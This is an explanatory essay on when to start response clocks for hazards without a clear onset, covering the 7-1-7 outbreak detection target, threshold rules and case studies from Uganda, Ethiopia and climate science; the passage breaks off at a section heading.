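# When the response clock should start for hazards with no clear onset

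## Response clocks and hazards without a clear first day

A response clock counts the days from a starting date to a later step, such as the day a health service detected an outbreak or the day it acted. The choice of starting date can determine whether a response meets its time limit. The *FAQ* of the 7-1-7 Alliance, a partnership of countries and health bodies that time their outbreak responses, gives a hypothetical malaria example. A surveillance system detects the outbreak on 2 May 2022, nine days after the end of the first week with 50 or more cases, the country's alert level. If the alert level were 100 cases a week, the clock would start on 30 April and the delay would be two days. The district would then meet a seven-day limit that it otherwise misses, even though the outbreak and the detection date are the same.

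A response clock counts from a date called its time zero. For a factory explosion, time zero is known to the minute. It is not clear for an infection that is always present in a district and slowly becomes more common, or for an AI system's skill at a dangerous task when that skill improves a little with each version. These are gradual hazards, meaning dangers that grow by degrees and have no clear first day. Anyone who wants to time the response to a gradual hazard has to choose time zero, and outbreak control is the field that has written rules for choosing it and real dates to test them on.

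### What the counts are for

A health ministry can use a response clock to find out where delays occurred. For *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) worked with officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The officials reconstructed the dates of 41 public health events from 2018 to 2022 and recorded what had delayed detection, notification and response. They named 41 obstacles to detection. In 12 of these, health workers had not known of the disease or had not suspected it, and 25 of the 41 were in health facilities or communities. Obstacles to notification and response were more often at the district, state or provincial level.

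According to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Ugandan health officials recognised that low community awareness had delayed the detection of anthrax and viral haemorrhagic fevers, so they prioritised educational materials on those diseases in the national plan for 2023. For this kind of learning, a start date that is off by a few days is nearly as useful as an exact one, because the obstacle to detection is the same.

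A two-day difference can still matter for accountability when a government reports to a donor on whether it met a seven-day limit. The Pandemic Fund, which gives grants for pandemic preparedness, has put the 7-1-7 target into its results framework.

Comparing response times between places and years requires everyone to choose time zero by the same rule. Bochner and colleagues reviewed the earlier literature and found that several groups had published timeliness figures, but nobody could pool or compare them because there were no standard definitions. Even with standard definitions, the 7-1-7 Alliance advises caution in comparing jurisdictions on a small number of events, because some diseases are easier to detect quickly than others and jurisdictions don't control which diseases they face.

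Outbreak control adopted response clocks largely out of dissatisfaction with capacity scores, the usual measures of preparedness before COVID-19. One such score, the Joint External Evaluation, grades a country on dozens of indicators for things such as laboratories, staff and plans. The pandemic showed the limits of these scores, as Bochner and colleagues recount, and an independent panel that reviewed the world's response called for measures closer to how systems perform under real stress. A list of dates is one such measure because it records what a system did on a particular occasion. It can show, for example, that a well-equipped laboratory received its sample three weeks late.

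There is also an epidemiological reason to count days. In *7-1-7*, WHO staff members Mayigane, Vedrasco and Chungong (2023) argue that any delay in detection, notification or response directly affects the outcome of an event. If an unchecked infection doubles every week, a week's delay leaves the response team with twice as many patients.

### The 7-1-7 target

The best-known response clock in public health dates from August 2021, when Frieden, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *7-1-7*, proposed it in *The Lancet*. Health systems should detect every suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible public health authority within 1 day of detection, and complete a set of early response actions within 7 days of notification. This takes four milestones, that is, four dated steps in the history of an event. Write *t*₀ for the date of emergence, *t*_d for detection, *t*_n for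 notification and *t*_r for the completion of the early response. An event meets the full target if

- *t*_d − *t*₀ ≤ 7 days,
- *t*_n − *t*_d ≤ 1 day, and
- *t*_r − *t*_n ≤ 7 days.

The designers based the limits on past performance. A study of 296 outbreaks between 2017 and 2019 had found a median of 8 days to detection and 3 days to notification. The designers compared these figures with the incubation periods of epidemic diseases and aimed for limits that were ambitious but achievable. In the five-country study, 54% of the 41 events met the limit for detection, 71% for notification and 49% for early response; 27% met all three. The countries had picked events that represented their main risks and had data available, so the percentages do not describe outbreaks in general. Many of the events, however, fell close to the detection limit. The median detection delay, from *t*₀ to *t*_d, was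 6 days, so moving time zero back by two days would turn an event at that median from a pass into a fail.

The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Milestone Dates Reference Guide* defines the date of detection as the day on which any source or system first recorded the event. A recorded suspicion is enough, such as a line in a clinic's log book, a laboratory request form, or a community health worker's note. Laboratory confirmation counts as part of the early response. A recorded suspicion still counts as detection even if the clinician suspected the wrong disease, as long as the case met the definition for reporting.

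Some discretion remains. Each country decides what counts as a reportable event, and where only confirmed cases count, the detection date is usually the day of the positive test. The same patient can therefore have different detection dates in different countries. The 7-1-7 Alliance also treats unread database alerts and unread news articles differently. If a database shows on 4 February that a district has passed its alert level and the analyst notices on 6 February, detection happened on the 4th, and the two-day delay counts against notification. If media-scanning software logs a newspaper article on 4 January and the analyst identifies it as a signal on 6 January, detection happened on the 6th. One can argue for this difference on the grounds that an article is not a record of an outbreak until somebody reads it as one.

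Notification means the first report to an authority with a duty to act, often the district health office. It is separate from a country's formal notification to WHO, which typically comes later. The early response consists of seven actions:

- starting an investigation;
- analysing the outbreak and making a first assessment of the risk;
- confirming the cause in a laboratory;
- starting appropriate treatment and infection control in health facilities;
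- starting countermeasures in the affected communities;
- informing and consulting the public;
- setting up a body to coordinate the work.

The milestone is the date of the last of these actions, excluding any the event did not require. "Completion" is slightly misleading, because several of the actions count as complete on the day they begin.

The later steps all leave some written record, at least in principle, but emergence may not. Of the three intervals, only the first, the detection delay, depends on *t*₀, so uncertainty about when an outbreak began affects only that interval.

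### Three rules for the date of emergence

The Alliance's guide has three rules for defining emergence, and which one applies depends on how a country classifies the disease.

- For an endemic disease, one normally present in the place, emergence is the date on which new cases rose above their usual level by an amount fixed in advance. In the guide's example a district's malaria cases pass 50 per 100,000 people in week 32 of the year. The district adds up its figures weekly, so the date of emergence is the last day of that week.
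- For a non-endemic disease, it is the date on which the index case, or the first case with an epidemiological link to it, first had symptoms. An outbreak of Ebola emerges with the first symptom of its first known patient, and an outbreak of avian influenza with the first known sick bird, or the first dead one if nobody recorded symptoms.
- For other health threats, it is the date on which the threat first met the existing criteria for a reportable event.

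Under the rule for endemic diseases, anyone with the case counts and the threshold that applies can work out the date. Some countries have more than one threshold. The African region's surveillance guidelines, for example, distinguish an "alert" threshold from others. In such cases, the 7-1-7 Alliance recommends using the first threshold that should trigger an investigation or a response.

For non-endemic diseases, the rule starts the clock when a patient's symptoms begin, perhaps weeks before any official hears of the case. *Implementation of early warning, alert and response*, a study of the 2023 Marburg virus outbreak in Tanzania, counted detection as timely if it came within seven days of the index case's first symptoms. Strictly, the index case is the first patient noticed and the primary case is the first person infected, though some writers use "index case" for both. Because the rule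 also covers a linked case, investigators can date emergence from a patient who fell ill before the first one noticed. The 7-1-7 Alliance warns that the date of emergence is often unknown at detection and may move as earlier cases come to light. The date moved this way in the 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, after the outbreak was officially declared in the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 15 May.

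The third rule is the least settled. The guide illustrates it with a contaminated food product, but the date it gives is when symptoms first appeared among people exposed to the product, which is in effect the rule for non-endemic diseases. The two dates are the same if one sick person is enough to make the event reportable, but differ if a country requires a cluster of cases. The Alliance now recommends the target only for infectious diseases because the target's designers developed it for them, though investigators have at times used it for contaminated food.

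Whether a disease is classified as endemic can change time zero by weeks. In the imaginary malaria outbreak, the district had already diagnosed 25 cases in the week that ended on 9 April. Under the endemic rule these cases are background, and the detection delay is 9 days. If the country had been free of malaria and had classified it as non-endemic, time zero would have been the date of the first patient's first symptom, no later than 9 April, and the delay would have been at least 23 days. Popular accounts tend to omit this distinction. In Global Health NOW's *7-1-7 Target Proven to Prevent Outbreaks Before They Spread*, an executive of Resolve to Save Lives, the organisation that developed the target, describes the first limit as detection "within seven days of the first case". That is a fair summary for Ebola, but it doesn't identify a start date for malaria in a district that has cases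 every week.

### Its standing at WHO

The target has moved fairly quickly from a journal proposal into official use. WHO's regional office for Africa adopted it in a strategy for 2022 to 2030, and in August 2023 WHO made it the basis of its Early Action Reviews, which are short assessments of the first phase of an outbreak. WHO's Fourteenth General Programme of Work, which sets the organisation's goals for 2025 to 2028, also includes the target. The 7-1-7 Alliance describes its role there as a joint outcome indicator, meaning that WHO's secretariat and member states share responsibility for it.

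WHO's *Proposed programme budget 2026–2027* (2025) includes an indicator for the timeliness of detection, notification and response, with 7-1-7 as the new target, but the January 2025 version left the baseline and target values blank. WHO planned to submit the final set of indicators to the World Health Assembly that May. Its earlier indicator definitions (WHO, 2024) used a simpler measure, the average number of days between "event onset" and the initial response, across all events reportable under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs such reports. The entry gives no rule for determining onset, so two countries could report on the same indicator but start the clock at different points. It also mentions a plan to integrate timeliness targets, which it writes as 7-1-1-28.

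The limits are getting shorter. On 12 October 2026, WHO (2026) launched a strategy for its pandemic intelligence hub that aims for every country to be able to detect and understand new health threats within 24 hours of their appearance by 2030. A one-day limit leaves very little room for disagreement about which day a threat appeared.

### Why a gradual hazard has no single date

The day a hazard began can be unclear because evidence is missing or because no such day exists. In an Ebola outbreak, one person fell ill first, on a particular day. Investigators may never identify that person or day, but better records would help. When malaria rises from its normal level, even complete patient records would not show which day the outbreak began. Someone has to decide how large a rise counts as an outbreak, and several answers may be reasonable.

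How much this matters depends on how fast the hazard grows. Suppose that a quantity *q*, such as weekly cases, grows exponentially from a level *q*₀ and doubles every *T* days:

*q*(*t*) = *q*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

It reaches a threshold *L* when 2^(*t*/*T*) = *L*/*q*₀, that is, on day *T* × log₂(*L*/*q*₀). Now let a second assessor prefer a threshold *k* times as high. The quantity reaches that one on day *T* × log₂(*kL*/*q*₀). Subtract the first date from the second, and both *L* and *q*₀ drop out:

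difference between the two dates = *T* × log₂(*k*)

The number of days in dispute depends only on the doubling time and the ratio between the two thresholds. For a given doubling time, it is the same whether the assessors disagree over 50 cases versus 200 or 5,000 versus 20,000.

| Doubling time | Thresholds differ by a factor of 2 | Factor of 4 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3 days | 6 days | 10 days |
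| 7 days | 7 days | 14 days | 23 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | 100 days |

The imaginary malaria outbreak fits the formula well. Cases rose from 78 to 152 between its last two weekly counts, a doubling time of about 7.3 days, so alert levels of 50 and 100 should be reached about 7.3 days apart. In the weekly figures, they are reached on 23 and 30 April, seven days apart.

Suppose the two assessors' thresholds differ by a factor of 4 and the target allows 7 days for detection. If the hazard doubles every 3 days, it crosses the two thresholds 6 days apart. Counting from the lower crossing, detection by day 7 passes on both clocks and detection after day 13 fails on both, so the assessors disagree only about the 6 days in between. That margin is awkward, as large as the median detection delay in the five-country study, but the target can still be used to distinguish a quick response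 from a slow one. If the hazard doubles every 30 days, the assessors disagree about any detection from day 8 to day 67. To pass on both clocks, an institution would have to detect the hazard at least 53 days before it reached the higher threshold, when the second assessor would say it had not yet emerged. A 7-day target cannot be usefully scored when the result depends on the choice of threshold for two months.

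Real growth is seldom so smooth, but whatever the shape of the curve, the days in dispute are those the quantity takes to climb from the lower threshold to the higher one. If it passes the lower threshold but never reaches the higher one, only the clock tied to the lower threshold starts.

### Five places to start the clock

Faced with this, one can take any of five positions on where the clock should start.

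- It should start at the true origin of the hazard, as the 7-1-7 target tries to do for Ebola, because the days before anyone noticed are part of the delay.
- It should start at a threshold crossing, the date on which a measured quantity first passes a level fixed in advance, so that everyone with the same data arrives at the same day.
- It should start at the first signal, the earliest recorded observation that could have prompted an inquiry, because before then the institution had nothing to act on.
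- It should start at confirmation, when a laboratory, committee or responsible body establishes that the hazard is real, because many signals turn out to be nothing.
- It should have no single starting date, and assessors should report several clocks side by side or measure something other than days, such as how large the hazard had grown by the time anyone acted.

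## Starting the clock when the hazard began

Researchers who time outbreak responses usually count from the day the earliest known patient fell ill. Records normally come no closer to the true origin, the day the first person caught the infection.

### Reasons to count from the origin

An outbreak does harm from its first day, whether or not anyone has noticed it. In *Early detection of cholera epidemics to support control in fragile states*, Ratnayake, Finger and colleagues (2020) simulated cholera outbreaks that began with three patients and in which each patient infected 2.5 other people on average. When the response came after 10 days, the median outbreak had 12 cases, and 8% of outbreaks had at least 20, a size the researchers considered hard to contain. When it came after 30 days, the median was 18 cases, and 32% of outbreaks had at least 20.

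Real outbreaks give this some support. *The geography of waiting* (Ugwu, Ugwu and colleagues, 2026) compares four outbreaks of Ebola and related viruses. Rwanda's 2024 Marburg outbreak went unrecognised for about 19 days and ended with 66 cases, and a 2025 Ebola outbreak at Bulape in the Democratic Republic of the Congo went unrecognised for 25 days and ended with 64. Uganda's 2022 outbreak went unrecognised for about 43 days and had 164 cases. In West Africa, about 85 days passed before WHO heard of an epidemic that would reach 28,616 cases. The paper fairly calls the comparison illustrative, since four outbreaks are very few and the quality of the response also affects the final size. The intervals also start at different points, with the West African count beginning at the first patient's death and the Ugandan one at the first symptoms.

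The true origin also doesn't depend on who was watching. Suppose a virus reaches two districts on the same day, and one detects it after 5 days and the other after 40. Both report it at once and finish their early response a week later. Their response times are identical if the clock starts at the first record, but 35 days apart if it starts at the origin. Only the origin clock counts all the time a hazard spread undetected, so any other clock lets a district improve its score by looking less carefully.

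However, the date in a database is the earliest one that investigators found, so unlike the true date, it depends on how hard they looked.

### The convention in the outbreak literature

*Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) used WHO's public outbreak notices from 1996 to 2009 to measure the time from each outbreak's estimated start to its discovery, and from that start to when the public heard about it. The chance that an undiscovered outbreak would be discovered on a given day rose by 7.3% a year. One of the researchers later wrote, in MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge*, that the median time to discovery had fallen from 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2008, but that there was still no proof this had improved outcomes.

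*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) extended the work by five years with the same definitions. It dated the start of an outbreak to the earliest recorded symptom onset, hospital admission or medical visit. A hospital or medical visit could also count as the discovery, so if nobody had recorded the onset, a single visit could in principle provide both dates, making the delay zero. Both studies left out endemic and seasonal diseases, so the convention was developed using outbreaks that do have a first case.

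In *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010*, Bruckner and Checchi (2011) timed outbreaks of endemic diseases from a threshold crossing, as the 7-1-7 target now does, and other outbreaks from the first symptoms of the primary case. They found 38 outbreaks in the published literature but could calculate a detection delay for only 16. The median delay was 29 days, with a range of 7 to 80. The 16 do not include an outbreak of Marburg virus in Angola, for which the review lists an onset of March 2005 and no delay. Hospital staff there had raised concerns about an unusual severe illness in October 2004. The median may therefore understate how long the worst outbreaks spread before detection.

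*Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) covers 296 outbreaks and helped the designers of the 7-1-7 target set their limits. It starts the clock at the first symptoms of the first case that investigators found. Only 184 of the outbreaks had the dates needed to calculate a detection delay.

| Study | Outbreaks timed | What counted as detection | Median delay |
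|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 281 | Earliest report, announcement, medical visit or laboratory result | 23 days |
| Bruckner and Checchi | 16 | Report to the highest appropriate authority | 29 days |
| Kluberg and colleagues | 342 | As in Chan and colleagues | 20 days |
| Impouma and colleagues | 184 | Alert to national authorities | 8 days |

The studies cover different countries and diseases and stop the clock at different events, so the last column cannot be read as a record of progress. Region alone makes a large difference. In Kluberg and colleagues' data, the median was 27 days in Africa and 5 days in the Western Pacific.

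Impouma and colleagues did find that the median in their own data fell from 14 days in 2017 to 4 in 2019. Over the same years, though, the share of outbreaks with usable dates fell from 73% to 54%. If the outbreaks without dates had also spread longest before anyone noticed, the real improvement was smaller.

The median also differed by type of disease. It was 2 days for diseases spread by food or water and 28 days for vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles. Impouma and colleagues suggest that this is partly because one confirmed case of cholera is enough to declare an outbreak, whereas most vaccine-preventable diseases require several cases over a period of time. A clock that starts with the first measles case may therefore run for days or weeks before surveillance rules require an alarm.

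### A default value in the cholera data

Ratnayake and colleagues also collected dates for 76 real cholera outbreaks between 2008 and 2019, mostly in fragile or conflict-affected states. The median time to detection was 5 days from the first patient's first symptoms and 0 days from that patient's arrival at a clinic. At face value, almost all of the delay came before the patient sought care, and health workers usually raised the alarm on the day they saw the patient.

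The values vary suspiciously little. The time from first symptoms to clinic has an interquartile range of 5 to 5 days, meaning that the middle half of the outbreaks all have the same value, even though people with cholera wait different lengths of time before going to a clinic.

The way the researchers filled in missing dates explains this. The date of first symptoms was missing for 51 of the 76 outbreaks, so they set it at 5 days before the clinic visit, the median among outbreaks with a recorded onset. If the clinic date was also missing, they counted back 5 days from detection. (The paper's table of definitions gives a different substitute, one day before the clinic visit, but the published quartiles fit the five-day rule.) With 51 of the 76 values set at 5, the median must be 5 whatever the other 25 values are. The quartiles will also be 5 unless at least 19 of those 25 values are above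 5 or at least 19 are below it.

The 0-day figure has a similar weakness. When the clinic date was missing, the researchers used the detection date instead, which automatically made the interval between the two zero.

Ratnayake and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated dates limit accuracy. In two-thirds of these outbreaks, the clock in effect started at the clinic visit or at detection, with a constant added. If one village's first patient lay ill at home for three weeks, another's went to a clinic the next morning, and nobody recorded either onset, both are assigned the same five-day delay. The default therefore also removes the variation in unseen time, which was the main reason for counting from the origin.

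### Mubende, 2022

On 17 September 2022, Uganda's emergency operations centre learned of a suspected viral haemorrhagic fever in a young man at the regional hospital in Mubende, a central district. He died the next day. On 19 September a laboratory confirmed Sudan virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease, and the health ministry declared an outbreak on 20 September.

Several others had fallen ill before him. According to Kiggundu, Ario and colleagues (2022), in *Outbreak of Ebola Virus Disease Caused by Sudan ebolavirus*, local leaders reported on the day of the laboratory result that six people in their communities had died since 13 August. *Sudan virus disease outbreak in Uganda*, written while the outbreak was still growing, estimated that the virus had circulated for three weeks before detection. After a fuller investigation, Kabami, Ario and colleagues (2024), in *Ebola disease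 outbreak caused by the Sudan virus in Uganda, 2022*, estimated the delay at about six weeks.

Accounts differ on the exact number of days. Lamorde's (2023) presentation for the 7-1-7 Alliance, *Introduction to 7-1-7*, dates emergence to 5 August and detection to 17 September and gives the delay as 46 days. Those dates are 43 days apart; 46 days is the time from 5 August to the declaration on 20 September. Kiggundu et al. and Kabami et al. both put the earliest known onset on 8 August, which makes the detection delay 40 days. Ugwu et al. also start from 8 August but count to the declaration, which gives 43 days.

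| Possible time zero | Event | Days to detection on 17 September |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Date of emergence in Lamorde's presentation | 43 |
| 8 August | First symptoms of the earliest known patient | 40 |
| 13 August | First of the six reported community deaths | 35 |
| 11 September | First symptoms of the first confirmed patient | 6 |

Choosing between the first two rows hardly matters, because both dates put Uganda far outside the seven-day limit, but the last row changes the result. According to *Outbreak of Ebola Virus Disease in Uganda* (2022), the man in the regional hospital fell ill on 11 September. If investigators had traced no cases before his, Uganda would have met the detection target with a day to spare.

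Much of what a health ministry would want to learn from the outbreak also happened in the 40 days. The outbreak had 164 confirmed and probable cases and 77 deaths. All 22 probable cases were fatal, and *An Epidemic Model for Multi-Intervention Outbreaks* places 19 of them before the first confirmed patient was detected. Of 43 early patients whose movements investigators could trace, 26 had first gone to private clinics. Staff there and elsewhere mostly treated early patients for malaria, typhoid or peptic ulcers. Eighteen people went to one small clinic with other complaints and came back about a week after discharge with symptoms of the virus. Kabami and colleagues were surprised that this clinic reported nothing, and that community health workers did not report the families in which several people died in August.

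Once the regional hospital suspected a haemorrhagic fever, notification took less than a day. The early response took nine days, two more than the target. If the clock had started on 17 September, the ministry would therefore have seen the problems with isolation rooms and money for contact tracing, but not the problem at the private clinics. Uganda detected its 2025 outbreak of the same virus sooner, 10 days after it emerged, according to Resolve to Save Lives.

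### When nobody can find the first case

Investigators in Mubende never identified the primary case. The earliest known patient probably caught the virus at a health facility with incomplete records, so somebody else almost certainly had it before 8 August. Kiggundu and colleagues also counted people without a positive test as probable cases only if they had died, so someone who fell ill in July and recovered without being tested would not appear in the data.

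Defenders of the origin clock can reply that a count from the earliest known case is still useful as a minimum. Detection in Mubende took at least 40 days, and finding an earlier patient could not turn that failure into a pass. Researchers can also sometimes estimate the date of the first infection statistically. A pass is less secure, because finding one earlier patient can overturn it, as the six-day figure shows. The count also requires a recorded onset date for at least one early patient, which most of the cholera outbreaks lacked.

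### Diseases that incubate for years

A seven-day limit looks unrealistic for leprosy. The average incubation period is five years, and the first obvious signs can take up to 20 years to appear, according to *Development of a questionnaire to determine the case detection delay of leprosy*. Drug-resistant tuberculosis is similarly difficult because tuberculosis can lie dormant for years and only a laboratory test can show that a strain is resistant.

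The 7-1-7 target avoids part of this problem by counting from first symptoms instead of infection. For Ebola this leaves out little time, since the incubation period is short, with a median of 6 days in Mubende. For leprosy it leaves out years of possible undetected spread, which the clock was supposed to measure, because researchers assume that people can pass on the infection before they have symptoms. But nobody could meet the limit for leprosy if the clock started at infection.

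A better answer is to keep the origin as time zero and vary the limit by disease. *Timeliness of infectious disease reporting, the Netherlands, 2003 to 2017* compares reporting delays with each disease's incubation period and serial interval, which is the time between the first symptoms of one patient and those of the person they infect. Between 2013 and 2017, the median delay was shorter than the serial interval for six of the eight diseases assessed this way. The median serial interval was 13 days in the Mubende outbreak, and Ratnayake and colleagues use 5 days for cholera. Seven days is about half a generation of Sudan virus but more than one generation of cholera, and the 40 days in Mubende were long enough for about three generations of the virus. Limits scaled to each disease would be harder to explain to a minister than a flat seven days, but they would at least be more comparable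 across diseases.

### Judging people for what they could not see

Many people at first think the origin clock is unfair because it counts the days before the first report against responders, even though nobody can respond to an outbreak that nobody knows about.

The main reply is that the clock measures the whole system, including its blind spots, and not the conduct of any one official. Someone in the capital who first heard of the Mubende outbreak on 17 September and acted that day did nothing wrong, but the system still took 40 days. For much of that time, bereaved families and a clinic whose patients kept coming back had information about the outbreak, but it did not reach anyone with a duty to act on it. Ugwu and colleagues similarly trace most long delays to missing roads, laboratories, trained staff and trusted ways to report. They treat the delay as a measure of what a district lacks,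 without blaming the people who work there.

The reply is a good one as long as people who use the figure don't treat the detection delay as a grade for a particular health office. If a donor or a newspaper does, the complaint about fairness is correct. The 7-1-7 target helps a little because it separates notification and response from detection, so readers can still see that notification in Mubende was fast even though detection was slow.

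Some of the delay would also remain in any system a country could realistically build. In a district where malaria is common, even a good clinic has little reason to suspect Ebola in a single patient with a fever, and only 13% of the patients in this outbreak had unexplained bleeding. The seven days partly allow for this. The origin clock also cannot time an outbreak of malaria in such a district, because there is no first patient to count from.

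## Starting the clock at a threshold fixed in advance

Where malaria is always present, a health office can decide in advance how many cases in a week are too many and start the clock when the count reaches that number. This is how the 7-1-7 target works for endemic diseases.

Assessors who apply the same threshold don't have to judge whether an early patient was part of the outbreak. If national guidelines require an investigation at 50 cases a week, an office that has counted 50 cases in a week knows it has to act, so it is also fair to start the clock that day. AI developers use the same reasoning when they set capability thresholds before testing a model.

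### The malaria example in full

In the 7-1-7 Alliance's imaginary malaria outbreak, the district's weekly counts were:

| Week | Malaria cases |
|---|---|
| 3–9 April | 25 |
| 10–16 April | 37 |
| 17–23 April | 78 |
| 24–30 April | 152 |

The count first reaches the alert level of 50 in the third week, so the date of emergence is the last day of that week, 23 April. Surveillance detects the outbreak on 2 May, 9 days later.

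Two parts of this rule could easily have been different: the alert level, and the day of the week on which the clock starts.

| Alert level (cases a week) | Delay from the last day of the week | Delay from the first day of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 days | 22 days |
| 50 | 9 days | 15 days |
| 100 | 2 days | 8 days |

Only one of the six combinations meets the seven-day limit. The Alliance's choice of the last day is sensible, because nobody can know a weekly total before the week ends, but it is slightly generous. If the 78 cases were spread evenly over the third week, the 50th was diagnosed on about 21 April, which would make the delay 11 days.

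A response team compiled the counts in the example from clinic records after the alarm. Many of the 292 cases had never reached the surveillance system, which explains why the delay is so long. Detection is dated from when the figures are in the database, so the delay would have been two days if the district had entered all 78 cases on Monday 25 April. The other seven days must come from missing or late reports. With an endemic disease, the detection delay therefore depends largely on how quickly and completely clinics report their cases.

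### Where the level comes from

In the example the number 50 is simply given. Real programmes usually calculate a level from past counts. *Effectiveness of 24-h mobile reporting tool during a malaria outbreak*, a study from Mpumalanga province in South Africa, describes a WHO formula that the country's health department uses. It takes the average number of cases per week over the previous five years, *m*, and adds two standard deviations, *s*, a measure of how much the counts usually vary:

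*L* = *m* + 2*s*

Other formulas exist for the same disease, even in the same province. *Evaluation of an operational malaria outbreak identification and response system* describes a programme in Mpumalanga that used binomial probabilities to set two thresholds specific to each clinic. The researchers compared these with other recommended thresholds on past data. The date of emergence of a malaria outbreak in Mpumalanga could therefore depend on which formula the assessor used.

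An alert level that health officials recalculate every year can miss a gradual hazard, because the hazard raises the level as it grows. Suppose the level is the average number of cases in the same week of the previous five years, plus two standard deviations. If a district had 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 cases in those years, the average is 120 and the standard deviation is 15.8. The level is then 151.6, and this year's 150 cases fall just below it. If cases rise to 160 next year, the level will rise to 161.6. In general, if cases rise by *d* each year to a current count of *x*, the average is *x* − 3*d* and two standard deviations are about 3.16*d*. The level is then about *x* + 0.16*d*, always slightly above the current count, so the clock never starts however long the rise continues. (This uses the sample standard deviation. The population version gives a level slightly below *x*, so the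 district would barely cross it.) For a slow hazard, fixing the threshold in advance should therefore include fixing the comparison period.

### Measles in Geze Gofa

In January 2025, measles broke out in Geze Gofa, a district of about 105,000 people in southern Ethiopia. *Evaluation of measles outbreak response in Geze Gofa district, South Ethiopia region* (Fekadu, Hassen and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 cases, none fatal. The first patient was a mother who fell ill on 4 January after a trip to a neighbouring district that had measles. Her symptoms were mild and she didn't seek care. Her three-year-old daughter then fell ill, and the family took her to a health centre. A health worker there suspected measles, told the district health office the same day and referred the girl to a hospital. She came home after four days of treatment, and the next day health workers searched the neighbourhood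 and found more cases.

Fekadu and colleagues date detection to 15 January, when suspected cases reached five, the national threshold for declaring an outbreak. They date emergence to the mother's first symptoms, so the delay is 11 days and the district misses the target.

This calculation starts the clock with a single patient and stops it with a cluster of five. If an outbreak requires five cases, this one emerged on 15 January and the district detected it in 0 days. If one case is enough, the health centre's suspicion should probably count as detection under the 7-1-7 Alliance's rules, provided a single suspected case was reportable. The health worker reported the case, and the district's emergency officer told the researchers that staff knew to report notifiable cases immediately.

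Fekadu and colleagues don't give the date of the girl's visit to the health centre. If the search took place on 15 January, after four days of treatment, the visit was on about 10 January. That is 6 days after the mother's first symptoms, so the district meets the target. The date is uncertain because Fekadu and colleagues also put the visit seven days after the mother's symptoms had disappeared, which would make it 11 January at the earliest. A visit after 11 January would miss the target.

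| Date of emergence | Detection at the girl's visit, about 10 January | Detection at the fifth suspected case, 15 January |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's first symptoms, 4 January | 6 days | 11 days |
| Fifth suspected case, 15 January | −5 days | 0 days |

The two consistent answers are 6 days and 0 days. The other two answers combine a start date for one kind of event with a detection date for another, and one of them implies that the district detected the outbreak before it emerged.

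Which consistent answer is right depends on whether measles counts as endemic, and assessors can be unsure about that. Ethiopia has regular measles outbreaks, but a health worker in Geze Gofa said there had been no cases there before. An example from the 7-1-7 Alliance supports the cluster reading. In it, a measles outbreak has gone on for three weeks without anyone analysing the data. The outbreak counts as detected only when an analyst records a newspaper report about a cluster of deaths, so any earlier clinic records of individual children don't count.

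The 0-day delay does not show that the response was fast. The count reached five because health workers went out and searched, so if they had gone a week later, it would have reached five a week later and the delay would still have been 0. A better version of the rule would start the clock on the day the fifth patient fell ill, just as the malaria example uses the week of diagnosis rather than the week the response team found the records.

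The choice also affects what the ministry would try to fix. Fekadu and colleagues attribute the 11-day detection delay mainly to a lack of active surveillance in the community. But if detection and notification both happened on about 10 January, the early response took about 17 days instead of 11 and becomes the main problem. Vaccination was delayed ten days to wait for laboratory results, although national guidelines allowed it to begin once cases were clearly linked.

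Another body's threshold gives a different date. In a report on measles in Ethiopia, WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* counted a district as having an active outbreak if it had three or more laboratory-confirmed cases within a month. Four of the five samples from Geze Gofa were positive, but the results did not come back until about 26 January. If emergence is dated to those results, the outbreak emerged about 11 days after the district detected it.

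### When a trend emerges from the noise

Climate scientists have the same problem on a scale of decades. Temperatures vary naturally from year to year, so no single year is plainly the first of a warmer climate. In *Time of emergence of climate signals*, Hawkins and Sutton (2012) therefore define a place's time of emergence as the first year in which the ratio of warming to natural variability, *S*/*N*, passes a chosen value, such as 1 or 2. The signal *S* is the smoothed warming relative to the average for 1986–2005, and the noise *N* is the standard deviation of temperatures from one year to the next in simulations of the pre-industrial climate. Because the comparison period never changes, slow warming can't raise the threshold.

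If a place warms at a steady rate of *r* degrees a year, then *S* = *rt* after *t* years, and the ratio reaches a value *k* when

*t* = *kN*/*r*

With natural variability of 0.4°C and warming of 0.02°C a year, the ratio of warming to variability reaches 1 after 20 years and 2 after 40. If the place warms half as fast, the ratio reaches those thresholds after 40 and 80 years, so the gap between them doubles. As with exponential growth, the slower the hazard develops, the more the choice of threshold changes when the clock starts.

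Hawkins and Sutton used the median of 15 climate models to estimate when the ratio of warming to natural variability passes a given threshold. In many tropical regions it passes 1 by about 2022 and 2 before 2030, while in many places outside the tropics it doesn't pass 2 until after 2060. The models' dates for the same ratio differ by at least 30 years in the regions the researchers examined, and by as much as 60 in some, because the models differ in how fast each region warms and how much its temperature varies naturally. So assessors who agree on a threshold may still disagree on the date if they have different estimates of what is normal.

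Hawkins and Sutton measure noise as variation from one year to the next, whereas earlier studies used 20-year averages, which vary less and give earlier dates. They argue that year-to-year variation is more useful for adaptation because crops, ecosystems and people are used to it, and major harm is most likely when temperatures leave that range. This is a good way to choose a threshold because it is based on when people would need to do something differently.

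The choice of what to measure can matter even more than the ratio. In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) asked when people could have detected human influence on the climate if they had always had today's instruments. *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*, the researchers' Scientific American article about the study, gives a date of 1885 for the cooling of the stratosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere. The warming of the air below it emerged only in the second half of the 20th century. The response clock for climate change could therefore start on either of two dates at least 65 years apart.

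### First crossing and sustained crossing

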